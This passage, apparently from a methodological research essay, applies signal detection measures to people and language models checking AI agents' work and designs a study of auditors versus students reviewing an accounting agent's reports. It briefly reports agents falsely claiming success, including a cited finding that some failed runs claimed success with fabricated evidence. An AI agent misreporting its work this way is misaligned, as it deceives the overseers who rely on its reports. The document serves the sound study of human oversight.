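Peters and Scharlau compare their warning to the disclaimers that chatbots display, and doubt that such disclaimers work. They mention one study in which disclaimers did reduce overreliance, possibly because they stayed on the screen throughout. Their own participants noticed when the advice got worse, since their reported trust fell. That trust did not recover when the advice improved, but participants went back to using the advice as successfully as before.

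### Checking information that an AI has extracted

In some experiments, the signal is the AI's mistake. Braun, Greve and colleagues (2022), in *Meet Your New Colle(AI)gue*, asked 187 people, mostly economics students, to imagine working in human resources. The participants reviewed information that an AI had extracted from job applicants' CVs, and accepted each result or marked it as incorrect. A hit is an extraction error that the participant marked, so no recoding is needed.

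The researchers varied how accurate the AI was, how clearly the display linked each result to its source in the CV, and how much information appeared at once. The design significantly affected how well people supervised the AI. Braun, Greve and colleagues (2024) followed up with two online experiments in *Humans Supervising Artificial Intelligence*. They changed the information people received before the task and then the way results appeared during it. Both changes affected error detection.

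These effects could come from a change in sensitivity or only in the criterion. Colour that links a result to its source could make a wrong date easier to see, which would raise d′. Telling people beforehand that the AI makes mistakes could just make them mark more results as incorrect.

Braun and colleagues also predicted that people would check a more accurate AI less well, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to leave decisions to a machine. The prevalence effect leads to the same prediction, since a more accurate AI makes fewer errors. If the effect works here as it seems to in mammography, much of the decline would come from reviewers using a stricter criterion for calling a recommendation wrong.

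### Language models in the reviewer's place

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked whether a language model that checks another model's work is easier to fool when it sees a detailed account of that work. Five models reviewed restaurant recommendations that had to meet several requirements, such as a low price and good service. Half of the recommendations failed exactly one requirement, and the reviewer always saw a customer review that revealed the problem.

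The recommendation came either alone or with an account of how the assistant had reached it. The most elaborate account claimed to have double-checked a particular requirement, and in the faulty recommendations this was the one it broke. In these results, the customer reviews did not name the restaurant they were about:

| Account of the work | Accuracy | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
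| None | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.39 | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Short | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with a claim of double-checking | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 2.68 | −1.58 |

As the account grew more detailed, the models rejected more correct work but didn't miss more errors, so their accuracy fell. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models became more inclined to reject work, but no worse at telling errors from correct work.

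In about 60% of the false alarms, the model's stated reason was that it couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. Naming the restaurant removed this problem and cut false alarms sharply, but in three of the five models, false alarms still rose as the accounts became more detailed. In the other two, both made by Anthropic, they hardly changed.

The d′ values in the table are much weaker evidence than they appear, because the hit rates are so close to 100%. Each row pools 285 judgements of faulty recommendations, and the models missed about four errors with no account and none with the most elaborate one. The d′ of 2.68 for the most elaborate account therefore depends on the log-linear correction, which treats 285 out of 285 as 99.8%. A single miss would have reduced it to about 2.3, below the 2.42 for no account. With ten times as many judgements and still no misses, the corrected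 d′ would have been about 3.3.

Pooling the five models also hides a large change in one of them. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B wrongly rejected 58% of correct recommendations with no account and 96% with the most elaborate one. Its published c values, −1.29 and −2.05, imply that it caught every error in both conditions. These rates give a d′ of 2.19 with no account and 0.67 with the most elaborate one, which looks like a large loss of ability.

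If the model's d′ had stayed at 2.19 while its false-alarm rate rose to 96%, its hit rate should have been 99.995%, which 57 judgements per condition are too few to distinguish from 100%. The data therefore fit a pure change of criterion and a severe loss of sensitivity equally well. Telling them apart would require errors that the models sometimes miss, and Chen and colleagues suggest testing errors that are harder to find.

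The rise in false alarms does not depend on any correction. Chen and colleagues calculate that, when half the work is faulty, the detailed account is worth having only if a missed error is about fifteen times as bad as a false alarm. If one item in 20 were faulty, with the same hit and false-alarm rates, a missed error would have to be nearly 300 times as bad.

No people reviewed these recommendations. Two human annotators only classified a sample of the models' reasons for rejecting correct work. People may react to a detailed account in the opposite way and take it as a sign that someone has already checked the work, which is the risk that worried practitioners. Testing this requires people to review finished work by AI agents, with the agents' mistakes as the signal.

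## People checking an AI agent's answers and an AI judge's scores

Two 2026 studies come close to the test that the language-model experiment left open. In one, people checked the answers of a web-browsing agent. In the other, people with teaching experience checked an AI judge's scores for teaching videos. Neither study reports d′ or c, but both publish enough data to calculate them.

### An agent that looks things up on the web

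*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three small studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser while showing the user a trace, which consists of its plan, a log of its steps and screenshots. The first study examined how people check the agent. Twelve employees of a large technology firm ran several tasks at once and stepped in when they liked. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at this task ended with a wrong figure. In six attempts, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of those six participants noticed.

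These outcomes can't give a hit rate or a false-alarm rate for the person alone, because participants could change the plan or try again, so each reviewed something different. For the second study, the researchers fixed the agent's answers in advance.

### Three summaries of the agent's work

Twelve employees, eight of them from the first study, each reviewed nine finished tasks. The questions came from AssistantBench, a set of web research questions with known answers. Participants saw the question, the agent's answer and one of three summaries that the researchers had made by hand:

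- **Flowchart:** the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- **Citation:** a written justification of the answer, with phrases that open the relevant screenshots.
- **Specification:** a checklist of what a right answer requires, followed by the assumptions the agent had made.

Reviewers could also open the full trace before choosing whether the answer was correct, incorrect, or impossible to confirm with the information available. Each display came with two wrong answers and one right one.

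| Display | Wrong answers caught (hit rate) | Right answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 0.93 | +0.73 |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 0.92 | +0.41 |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 2.14 | +0.70 |

(The values of d′ and c pool everyone's answers and include the log-linear correction.)

People using the citation display caught 13 percentage points more of the wrong answers than people using the flowchart. They also rejected more right answers, and d′ was almost the same for both groups. On these figures, the catch rates differ because people using the citation display had a looser criterion for rejecting an answer.

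Participants' comments fit this reading. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable, and the flowchart shows little except the process. A display that makes every answer look slightly more reasonable, right or wrong, has the same effect on the two rates as a stricter criterion. Signal detection theory can't separate these two explanations, because the rates depend only on the distances between the curves and the criterion.

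The specification looks better on both counts, but its d′ of 2.14 depends on nobody having rejected the one right answer, and a single rejection would have cut it to 1.57. The specification was also the slowest display, at 525 seconds per task compared with 390 for each of the others, although these times include thinking aloud.

### Why these values are only an illustration

Each false-alarm rate comes from 12 people judging one answer. For the flowchart, the answer was that Andrew Ng, a well-known AI researcher, has the most followers on LinkedIn. If people find this claim easy to believe, the false-alarm rate will be low no matter which display they see.

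The wrong answers also differed between displays. With the specification, one wrong answer was that no gym near Tompkins Square Park in New York offered classes before 7am, though the answer key names three. A reader might doubt that claim even without a checklist. With the citation display, one answer gave the wrong Ted Danson series as his worst rated. Because each display always came with its own questions, nobody can separate the effect of the display from the difficulty of the questions.

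Pooling hides the differences between people, as it did for the fingerprint examiners, and there are very few answers to pool. The citation display beat the flowchart by three catches out of 23, which could easily be chance.

The scoring of "insufficient information" causes a further problem, as it did for inconclusive fingerprint comparisons. Partway through the study, the researchers realized that this was a fair answer to some questions, and before the analysis they decided to count it as correct on five of the nine tasks. Those five included both tasks that showed a wrong answer with the citation display, but only one of the two that showed a wrong answer with the flowchart. Unsure participants could therefore be credited with catching more errors with the citation display.

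The flowchart's only right answer was also among the five, so "insufficient information" counted as accepting it. If three of the 11 people who "accepted" the answer had really said that they couldn't confirm it, counting those three as flags would lower the flowchart's d′ from 0.93 to 0.13.

People can also score a hit for the wrong reason, as when a radiologist marks the wrong place in a breast that does contain a cancer. Chen and colleagues checked the reasons language models gave when reviewing restaurant recommendations, and found that in 98% of the catches the model had named the requirement that the recommendation broke. Participants in the agent study also wrote down their reasons, but the catch rates include every rejection, whatever the reason.

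### A new interface and higher confidence

The third study is much closer to a signal detection experiment. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four in a copy of the ordinary Magentic-UI display and four in a new interface that joined the specification to the full trace. Half the answers in each set were wrong. The researchers balanced the questions across the two displays, so every answer appeared in both. Participants had to choose yes or no and rate their confidence from 1 to 7. They had about five minutes per question and could use a browser freely.

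| Display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | d′ | c | Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | Confidence when accepting a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13 of 24 | 2 of 24 | 1.38 | +0.59 | 3.64 | 5.05 |
| New | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 2.15 | +0.98 | 4.82 | 4.71 |

(The counts follow from the published averages for each group of answers.)

Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues do not regard as meaningful. None of the increase came from catching more errors. The difference in d′ depends on two rejections of correct answers. If the displays were equally good, both would occur with the same display about half the time.

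People who caught an error did so faster with the new interface, in 230 seconds compared with 271. The confidence interval for this effect includes zero, so the finding is tentative.

More worryingly, people who missed an error were more confident with the new interface. The checklist may have contributed, because it followed the agent's own account and showed a green tick when the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement.

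With the original display, people were less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one. A manager could have caught some of the missed errors by sending the hesitant approvals to a second reviewer. With the new interface, people were about equally sure of both, so their confidence no longer helped identify missed errors.

The confidence ratings also allow an ROC analysis. A rough estimate from the published averages and spreads, assuming normally distributed ratings, gives an AUC of about 0.85 for the original display and 0.76 for the new one, which reverses the order given by d′. The difference is only about one standard error, so it doesn't show that the new interface is worse, but the reversal is a good reason to distrust the d′ of 2.15.

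The balanced design makes the comparison of the two displays fair, but with 24 wrong answers per display, the study could easily miss a real improvement of 20 percentage points in the catch rate. Many participants also used the browser to do the task themselves, which may have narrowed the difference between the displays, and several said they wouldn't do so in everyday life. Participants in all three studies were employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents, so the studies don't compare experts with novices.

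### When reviewers change their idea of a right answer

To calculate d′, a researcher must classify every answer as faulty or correct. In the first study, participants' own idea of a correct answer kept changing. One noticed that the agent had found five of the six tuna recipes on a website and decided that five was good enough. Others added dishes to an order after seeing the menu. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and the three people who noticed this each wanted a different calculation, using the average, highest or weekend price.

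Answer keys also depend on choices like these. For a question about shipping costs, the benchmark's answer assumes that the parcel isn't going to a home, because home delivery means ticking another box. In the second study, the key for a question about the beluga whale genome is a link to a folder, but the agent linked to a particular file in that folder. The researchers counted the agent's answer as right, and two of the 12 participants rejected it. Those were the only false alarms with the citation display, and the two participants may have just read the question more strictly.

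A reviewer's standard is what they consider an error, and their criterion is how much evidence they need before flagging one. A study that scores everyone against one answer key will confuse the two. Suppose a reviewer with a d′ of 2 and no bias catches 84% of errors and wrongly flags 16% of clean items, but a fifth of the items the key marks as faulty are fine by this reviewer's standard. The reviewer flags only 16% of those, so their overall hit rate drops to 70%. The study would report a d′ of 1.54 and a criterion (c) of +0.23, making the reviewer look less able to detect errors and more reluctant to flag them than they are.

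The choice of a fairness standard raised the same issue for hiring tools, but there the researchers could settle it beforehand. Here the standard changed while people were working. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues see this as a reason people will still need to review agents' work as models improve, since only the user knows what the user wants. That seems right, but a test with a fixed answer key leaves out part of what human review is for, because its hit rate measures how well people apply the experimenters' standard.

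### Experts checking an AI judge's scores

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, tested people checking an AI system's judgements instead of its answers. EduPanel scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing, and gives reasons. Twelve experts, all with a degree and teaching experience, first scored 12 videos on ten qualities without help. They then saw EduPanel's score for each, rated how far they agreed with it from 1 to 5, and could revise their own.

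The researchers had replaced some of EduPanel's scores with wrong ones, at least two points away from the originals. They warned the experts that the assistant could be wrong but did not mention the planted errors. They excluded planted errors that the experts could not have detected from the video alone, which left 26, nine too generous and 17 too harsh. For comparison, they used 80 unaltered scores that were within one point of the reference score.

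Counting an agreement rating of 1 or 2 as a flag, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and flagged 10% of the sound scores. The usual formulas give:

- d′ = −0.15 − (−1.28) = 1.13
- c = −½(−0.15 − 1.28) = +0.72

A d′ of 1.13 predicts an AUC of Φ(1.13/√2) = 0.79 under the equal-variance model, close to the reported 0.77. Both figures come from the same ratings, so the comparison checks the arithmetic and the equal-variance model but adds no new evidence that the experts were good at the task.

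The experts' criterion was reasonable, even though they missed more than half of the errors. About a quarter of the scores in this comparison were planted errors. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the best c for someone with the experts' sensitivity is about +0.99, which is stricter than the criterion they used.

The experts' d′ also depended on the size of the planted errors. They caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. With the same false-alarm rate of 10%, d′ rises from 0.73 for two-point errors to 1.41 for four-point errors. Much of the result therefore depends on which errors are planted, just as the fingerprint novices' results depended on the choice of non-matching prints.

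Real errors may be harder to catch. One biology video placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division, and all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they scored it alone. The experts were experienced teachers but not necessarily biologists, and one commented that they didn't know the subject well enough to judge. EduPanel flagged the mistake.

The reference scores are another weakness. One researcher set them after reading the experts' scores and discussion as well as EduPanel's comments, so the AI had some influence on the scores used to test it. Dong and colleagues repeated the analysis with four references made only from the experts' unaided scores, and the AUC stayed at 0.77 or 0.78. This largely resolves the problem, although the unaided scores are not very reliable either. The experts' agreement before they saw the AI's scores was only 0.38 on Krippendorff's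 α, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

The reported confidence interval for the AUC, 0.74 to 0.80, is probably too narrow for generalizing to other experts. The researchers calculated it by resampling the videos while keeping the same 12 experts, so it leaves out the variation between reviewers that radiology studies account for.

### Noticing an error and acting on it

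The experts often noticed an error but did not change their own score. They revised their scores almost as often when EduPanel's score was sound (17% of scores) as when it was a planted error (21%). Dong and colleagues conclude that experts can recognize a bad output without changing their ratings.

That is accurate, but it is weak evidence of a failure to act, because the only action available to the experts was to change their own earlier scores. An expert who had given a video a 4 and thought the planted 2 was absurd was right to keep the 4. Revisions after planted errors were seldom harmful. About 66 of the 312 judgements changed, and only about 11 of those moved toward the planted score and away from the reference.

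The first study of the browsing agent has clearer examples. Three participants had doubts about how the agent was working but decided not to check. One of them saw that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website, said that this rather defeated the purpose, and trusted the result anyway.

Two criteria can describe this, as they did for inconclusive fingerprint comparisons, with a lower one for noticing an error and a higher one for acting on it. Suppose EduPanel's experts could have overruled a score, but needed one standard deviation more evidence to overrule it than to disagree with it on paper. With a d′ of 1.13, they would have overruled about one in eight planted errors and about 1% of the sound scores. Their AUC for noticing errors would still be 0.77, even though most of the errors would have remained.

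Raising the criterion for action is sensible when acting has a serious downside. Stopping an agent may lose an hour of its work, while giving it a low rating on a form loses none. A study that collects only ratings will therefore tend to overstate how many errors people would stop at work, and one that records only interventions will understate how many they notice.

### Experts and novices on the same AI output

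No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared proven experts with novices at reviewing an AI agent's finished work, using both faulty and clean items, but there is plenty of related evidence. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarizes earlier work as showing that experts tend to follow AI advice too little and novices too much. This describes a difference in their criterion for rejecting advice, but it doesn't establish whether experts are better at telling good advice from bad.

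The nearest thing to a direct test is Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people from an online panel to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. An AI labelled each example, and in each set of 20 examples, four labels were wrong. The published rates of following wrong labels and ignoring right ones give these values, with the AI's mistakes as the signal:

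| Group and display | Wrong labels rejected (hit rate) | Right labels rejected (false-alarm rate) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors, label only | 34.0% | 20.6% | 0.41 | +0.62 |
| Non-tutors, label only | 24.5% | 13.4% | 0.42 | +0.90 |
| Tutors, label with written reasons | 25.0% | 15.6% | 0.34 | +0.84 |
| Non-tutors, label with written reasons | 20.3% | 11.5% | 0.37 | +1.02 |

The tutors contradicted the AI more often than the non-tutors but were no better at choosing when to do so. The pattern was the same with two other displays, which highlighted parts of the text. Written reasons made both groups more willing to accept labels of either kind.

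When shown only the AI's label, the non-tutors were right more often than the tutors (74% to 70%), because following an AI that is right 80% of the time works well for people who can barely tell when it is wrong. Out of 100 labels, 20 of them wrong, the tutors would catch about two more errors than the non-tutors but reject about six more correct labels. The tutors' greater scepticism would be better only if accepting a wrong label were at least three times as bad as rejecting a correct one.

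However, this experiment can't show what expertise does, because the tutors had no advantage without the AI. They were right 69.6% of the time and the non-tutors 71.4%. The tutors were also young, with an average age of 22. The first five labels people saw in each condition were always right, which may have taught everyone to trust the AI. Each display had four wrong labels, which is too few to score anyone individually.

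In the same study, people who worked without the AI disagreed with its labels more selectively than people who saw them. Their answers give a d′ for the AI's mistakes of 0.63 for tutors and 0.67 for non-tutors. Seeing the label seems to have lowered sensitivity by about 0.2 in both groups, as well as making them less inclined to reject it. The drop is modest for samples of this size, but it appears in both groups.

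Other recent experiments lack one of the two groups or one of the two rates:

- **Doctors:** *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians in dermatology, only three of them residents. After seeing an AI's answers, they corrected 110 wrong decisions and abandoned 23 right ones. These counts do not show how often the AI was wrong, so they can't give a hit rate.
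- **Students:** *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) gave 917 students AI-written code, some of it with bugs that the researchers had inserted, but had no professional programmers for comparison.
- **Writers:** *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) measured both misses and false alarms in people checking AI-written plans and drafts. It compared prompts that push people to think before accepting an output. Differences in false alarms between the prompts were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

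*Can AI write reports like a radiologist?* includes readers with different training, but they had to spot AI authorship rather than errors. Five readers each judged 125 reports of spine scans, 21 of them written by an AI. The general practitioner recognized 17 of the AI's reports and the radiologist 14, but the general practitioner also attributed 39 of the 104 human reports to the AI, compared with eight for the radiologist. After the log-linear correction, d′ is 1.81 for the radiologist and 1.14 for the general practitioner, so the radiologist was better at telling the reports apart despite having a lower hit rate.

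In the same study, one of the two residents had a d′ of 3.0 and the other had a d′ of −0.3, a far larger gap than the one between the radiologist and the general practitioner. With only one or two readers in each role, we can't tell how much of any difference comes from training and how much from the individual reader.

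## A study design for experts and novices checking agent output

Researchers could compare how well proven experts and novices check an AI agent's finished work. The agent receives a small company's supplier invoices and bank payments for one quarter, with a brief of eight numbered requirements. It matches payments to invoices and writes a one-page report on what the company still owes. It also leaves an action log of about 40 steps, showing each file it opened, each calculation it ran and the reasons it gave. A reviewer sees the brief, the report and the log, can open the invoices and payments, and decides whether to approve the report.

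The experts are auditors with at least five years' experience, and the novices are students who have passed one accounting course. A job title does not prove expertise. The tutors who checked an AI's labels did no better than non-tutors when both worked without the AI, so the researchers first ask everyone to match some invoices and payments by hand, and report the scores. Everyone also practises reading agent logs for an hour, because otherwise an auditor who has never seen a log could do worse than a student who has.

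### What makes an item faulty

An item is faulty if the finished report breaks a requirement in the brief or states something false. Mistakes the agent repaired don't count. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, examined 1,794 runs by software agents and found that 71% of the successful ones had recovered from at least one error. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports errors along the way in 36.9% of successful runs by research agents. If any mistake in the log made an item faulty, many good reports would be labeled faulty, and correct approvals of them would count as misses.

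An agent is sometimes right by luck, as when it correctly guesses that an invoice is in euros. The figure it reports is true, so the item is clean unless the agent also falsely claims in the report to have checked the currency. The researchers explain this rule to all the reviewers and practise it with them on a few borderline examples, so that everyone uses the same definition of an error.

### Establishing the truth

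The researchers write the invoices and payments themselves, so a script can calculate every correct figure. Two accountants who take no other part in the study check the rest of each report against the source files. They shouldn't rely on the agent's description of its work, because in 26% of the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues examined, the agent claimed success with fabricated evidence.

The accountants need to check the clean items as carefully as the faulty ones. Suppose an expert flags 80% of faulty items and 10% of clean ones, and a novice flags 60% and 30%. The expert's d′ is 1.35 higher than the novice's. If two of the 20 supposedly clean items contain an error that the accountants missed, the expert's measured false-alarm rate rises to 17% and the novice's to 33%, and the gap in d′ shrinks to 1.10. The expert's measured d′ falls more because the expert is more likely to flag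 the missed errors, and those correct flags are counted as false alarms.

When several reviewers mark the same place on a clean item, the accountants check it again without knowing who made the marks, because deferring to the auditors would guarantee the auditors good scores. If the accountants find a real error, they correct the answer key for everyone.

Researchers who collect failed agent runs often discard those where people disagree about where the error occurred. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) kept only 86 of 110 coding runs, because in the other 24 no two of the three annotators chose the same step as the critical mistake. Discarding such runs from a study of reviewers would remove many of the hardest items. A run that certainly failed is faulty even if people disagree about where it went wrong, so the study includes it when scoring overall verdicts but not when scoring location.

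### Clean items that look suspicious

In Zhao and colleagues' data, 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones showed visible signs of an error, such as an error message, so these signs are almost no help in judging whether the finished work is right. If the researchers chose only runs without visible errors as clean items, a novice could score well by flagging every log with an error message, much as the students in the fingerprint experiments could reject most unrelated prints. To avoid this, the study uses logs with visible errors for about three-quarters of both the faulty and the clean items. The right share may differ for an accounting agent, so the researchers should first check how often its own logs show errors.

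In the other quarter of the faulty items, the log shows no error message when the fault occurs. In one run that Zhao and colleagues describe, a command to enter a folder failed at step 2 without any message. The agent then built a whole website in the wrong folder, and no error appeared until step 23. A reviewer who reads only the error messages will miss failures like this.

### Seeded and natural errors

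Researchers who seed errors know what each error is and where it enters, but people may find seeded errors easier to catch than real ones. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, had an AI model review one-page briefs of company figures, some of which contained one planted wrong figure. When the wrong figure belonged to another company in the same brief, the model caught it 89% of the time, compared with 44% to 67% for other kinds of error. Copying the figure left a duplicate in the brief, which may have made the error easier to spot.

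Natural errors avoid this problem, but they can be rare. The model that drafted Lijo's briefs made no mistakes of its own in 140 drafts. If an agent gets 3% of its reports wrong, researchers need about 670 runs to collect 20 errors. They will also find only the errors that their own checks can detect.

A planted error should also affect the steps that come after it. In the 1,140 failed agent runs collected for *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a median of 48 steps followed the mistake that caused the failure. If an experimenter only changes a number in the finished report, the report will no longer match the log, and a reviewer could notice that without knowing any accounting. It is better to alter one step in the middle of the log and let the agent continue from there, so that everything afterwards follows from the mistake.

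The study uses 40 tasks, each with a faulty and a clean version. For 20 tasks, the researchers seed an error in the agent's run and let the agent continue, and they use the unaltered run as the clean version. For the other 20, they rerun the agent until they have one failed run and one successful run. Each reviewer sees one version of each task. Because every task has both versions, a confusing task affects both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, unlike in the browsing-agent study, where each display had its own questions. The researchers report results for seeded and natural errors separately, since an expert advantage that appears only with seeded errors may not carry over to real work.

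### Prevalence and instructions

A computer chooses the faulty or clean version at random for each reviewer and task, so about half of the items are faulty. An even split makes the estimate of d′ as precise as possible, or close to it. For a reviewer who checks 40 items with a 60% hit rate and a 20% false-alarm rate, the standard error of d′ is 0.43 if 20 items are faulty, 0.48 if ten are and 0.68 if four are. However, hit rates in the study won't predict hit rates at work, because of the prevalence effect.

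The researchers tell reviewers that each item has an even chance of being faulty, regardless of the others, so reviewers can't work out the last few answers by counting how many items they have flagged. They also tell reviewers that a missed error and a false alarm count equally. With these instructions the best criterion is neutral (c = 0), so a group with a positive or negative c is probably applying a habit from elsewhere. Reviewers get no feedback until the end, because novices would learn from it during the test.

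### What reviewers record

For each item, the reviewer:

1. marks every suspicious sentence, table cell or log step while reading, rates each mark from 1 to 5, and writes what is wrong and what would be right;
2. approves the report or sends it back;
3. rates their confidence in that decision from 1 to 5.

The decision gives d′ and c, and the confidence rating gives the ROC curve. There is no "insufficient information" button, so an unsure reviewer has to choose, gives a low confidence rating, and can add that more information would help. The marks show whether a reviewer who sent back a faulty report did so for the right reason.

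*CUADebug* (2026) asked its annotators for similar details about failed runs by computer-use agents, including the step where the failure began, the evidence, a correction and a confidence rating. Writing a correction takes time, but it separates reviewers who know what went wrong from those who have only a vague suspicion about a paragraph. Having to write one may also make people read more carefully than they would at work, so both groups' scores could be too high.

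### Scoring marks in reports and logs

An agent's error may become visible only later in its work. For example, an agent might misread a dollar invoice as euros at step 9, use the wrong amount for the next 20 steps, and give a wrong total in the third sentence of its report. In the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the decisive error typically came at step 7, and the first visible sign came at about step 16.

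Researchers who label failed runs mostly look for where the error began. Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest step that introduces a decisive error nobody repairs. They ignore later steps that only carry the error forward or reveal it. If one agent gives another a wrong instruction, the instruction is the source. When a tool returns bad information, annotators in *SearchAuditor* (2026) mark the step that called the tool if the call was wrong, and otherwise the first step that misused the result. In *CodeTracer* (2026), annotators start from the failed output and work backwards, asking at each point which earlier decision led to it.

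Even with careful rules, people often disagree about which step to mark. Zhang and colleagues had 22 graduate students in computer science label the runs, and compared 310 pairs of labels for the same run. The two labels named the same step in 40.3% of pairs, were within five steps of each other in 50.3%, and were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1%. In radiology, a small acceptance radius allows for marks that miss a lesion by a few millimetres. Here, a tolerance of five steps adds only ten percentage points of agreement, so most of the students who disagreed had probably chosen different events.

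*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) shows that a reviewer can correctly judge that a run failed and still mark the wrong place in the log. A human annotator reported a mistake in 23 of 30 failed runs and in only one of ten successful runs mixed in as decoys. But only two of the 23 marks fell within the stretch of the log where the agent's chance of success dropped decisively, and ten came after the point of no return. These results come from one annotator and depend on one definition of where a failure happens, but they are still a good reason not to judge reviewers by whether they find an exact step.

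The accounting study therefore treats each error as a chain. Before anyone reviews an item, the accountants list the step where the error enters, the steps that carry it and every sentence where it shows. The scoring rules are:

- A mark is correct if it touches any part of the chain and the written reason describes the error. The researchers separately record whether the reviewer also identified the source.
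- A mark can cover one sentence, table cell or log step. Without this limit, someone could highlight the whole page and catch everything.
- Several marks on one chain count as one correct mark, with the highest rating among them.
- If a mark touches two errors, it counts only for the one that its reason describes.
- A mark in the right place with the wrong reason is a false mark. Two scorers who don't know whether the reviewer was an expert judge the reasons, and the researchers report how often they agree.

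Some runs have no chain to list. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) describes runs that fail without any single decisive mistake. Reviewers can still approve these runs or send them back, but the runs don't count toward the location scores.

Counting chains matters most when one mistake causes many others. Suppose a wrong exchange rate makes six figures in the report wrong, and the report also misnames a supplier. A student marks all six figures but misses the name. An auditor marks the exchange rate in the log, explains that it affects all six figures, and marks the name.

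| | Wrong places marked in the report | Errors found, counting each chain once |
|---|---|---|
| Student | 6 of 7 (86%) | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| Auditor | 1 of 7 (14%) | 2 of 2 (100%) |

The auditor's mark explains six wrong figures, but a count of wrong places gives no credit for it.

Errors also differ in how much harm they do. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes a controlled experiment in which programmers who started from an automated review found more low-severity problems than programmers without one, but no more high-severity problems. Counting all problems equally would have made the automated review look more useful than it was.

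To allow for this, the accountants give each error a weight before the study. An error that would change a payment might get a weight of 3, and any other error a weight of 1. If a report has one of each, they count for 0.75 and 0.25 in the weighted AFROC. Because other people might choose different weights, the researchers also report the equal-weight results and the share of serious errors each group found.

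### Errors of omission

If an agent's report omits three unpaid invoices that it should list, the reviewer has no sentence to mark as wrong. Such errors are common in agents' work. Zhao and colleagues traced 14.9% of failed runs to a stated requirement that the agent had ignored or forgotten.

Reviewers can report an omission by marking the relevant line of the brief, such as "list every invoice with no matching payment", and writing what the report leaves out. If no line of the brief covers the omission, they can use a blank line at the end of the report. The accountants list all the omissions in advance, applying the same standard of what a competent report must contain to every item. Any other claimed omission counts as a false mark.

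Reviewers probably need to know a task's requirements to notice when an agent has ignored one. Zhao and colleagues had an AI model read the early part of each agent run and judge whether the run was already beyond recovery. In runs where the agent had ignored a requirement, the model detected the failure 3% of the time with only the task's name and 22% of the time with the core requirements as well. Its false-alarm rate on early parts of successful runs stayed at 2% to 3%, so the improvement was mainly in sensitivity.

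The researchers show the brief as plain text, not as a checklist. Knowing which requirements an agent is likely to neglect may be part of an auditor's expertise, and a checklist would give novices some of the same advantage. A checklist might suit a study of how to improve reviewing, but here it could hide the difference between experts and novices.

### Checking time

Reviewers who look longer usually find more. In Lijo's experiment, the AI reviewer could look up lines in the companies' financial statements, and nine lookups covered the whole brief. Lijo gave it 25 faulty briefs at each limit on lookups:

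| Lookups allowed | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 9 | 100% |

Lijo models this with a formula from the theory of search. If an error takes κ minutes to find on average, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/κ)

Suppose experts and novices find errors at the same speed, with a κ of eight minutes for both, but experts spend 12 minutes on each report and novices spend five. The experts catch 78% of the errors and the novices 46%. If both groups wrongly flag 20% of clean reports, d′ is 1.60 for the experts and 0.75 for the novices, and the difference comes entirely from the time they spend. Patience may be part of expertise, but a manager could also get novices to spend longer on each report by giving them more time.

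Reviewers' beliefs about the work affect how hard they look. In another part of the experiment, the AI reviewer checked 40 briefs, 12 of them faulty. When Lijo told it the true error rate of 30%, it caught all 12 errors. When he told it that only 3% of briefs were faulty, it made about seven fewer lookups per brief and missed nine of the 12. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed an error, it corrected the error, so it missed errors only because it looked less. These results come from one AI model with explicit costs in its instructions, and the formula ignores false alarms. They show how low effort can affect a reviewer's score, but not how people would behave.

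The accounting study gives each item a time limit of four or ten minutes, chosen at random. Recording time and adjusting for it afterwards can't fully solve the problem, because a reviewer who spots an error at once may stop early, so a short time can mean either a careless review or an easy catch. If the auditors lead by the same amount at both limits, they are probably better at judging what they read. If their lead is large at four minutes and small at ten, their advantage is mostly speed.

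The software still records when people finish, which log steps they read and which source files they open. The researchers report the spread of these figures as well as the averages. Lijo's reviewer, for example, usually checked everything or nothing, so an average of four or five lookups would have described hardly any of its reviews. With an average limit of seven minutes, 40 items take at most four hours and 40 minutes, which the researchers can split into three sessions.

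### Estimating d′ and c with a mixed model

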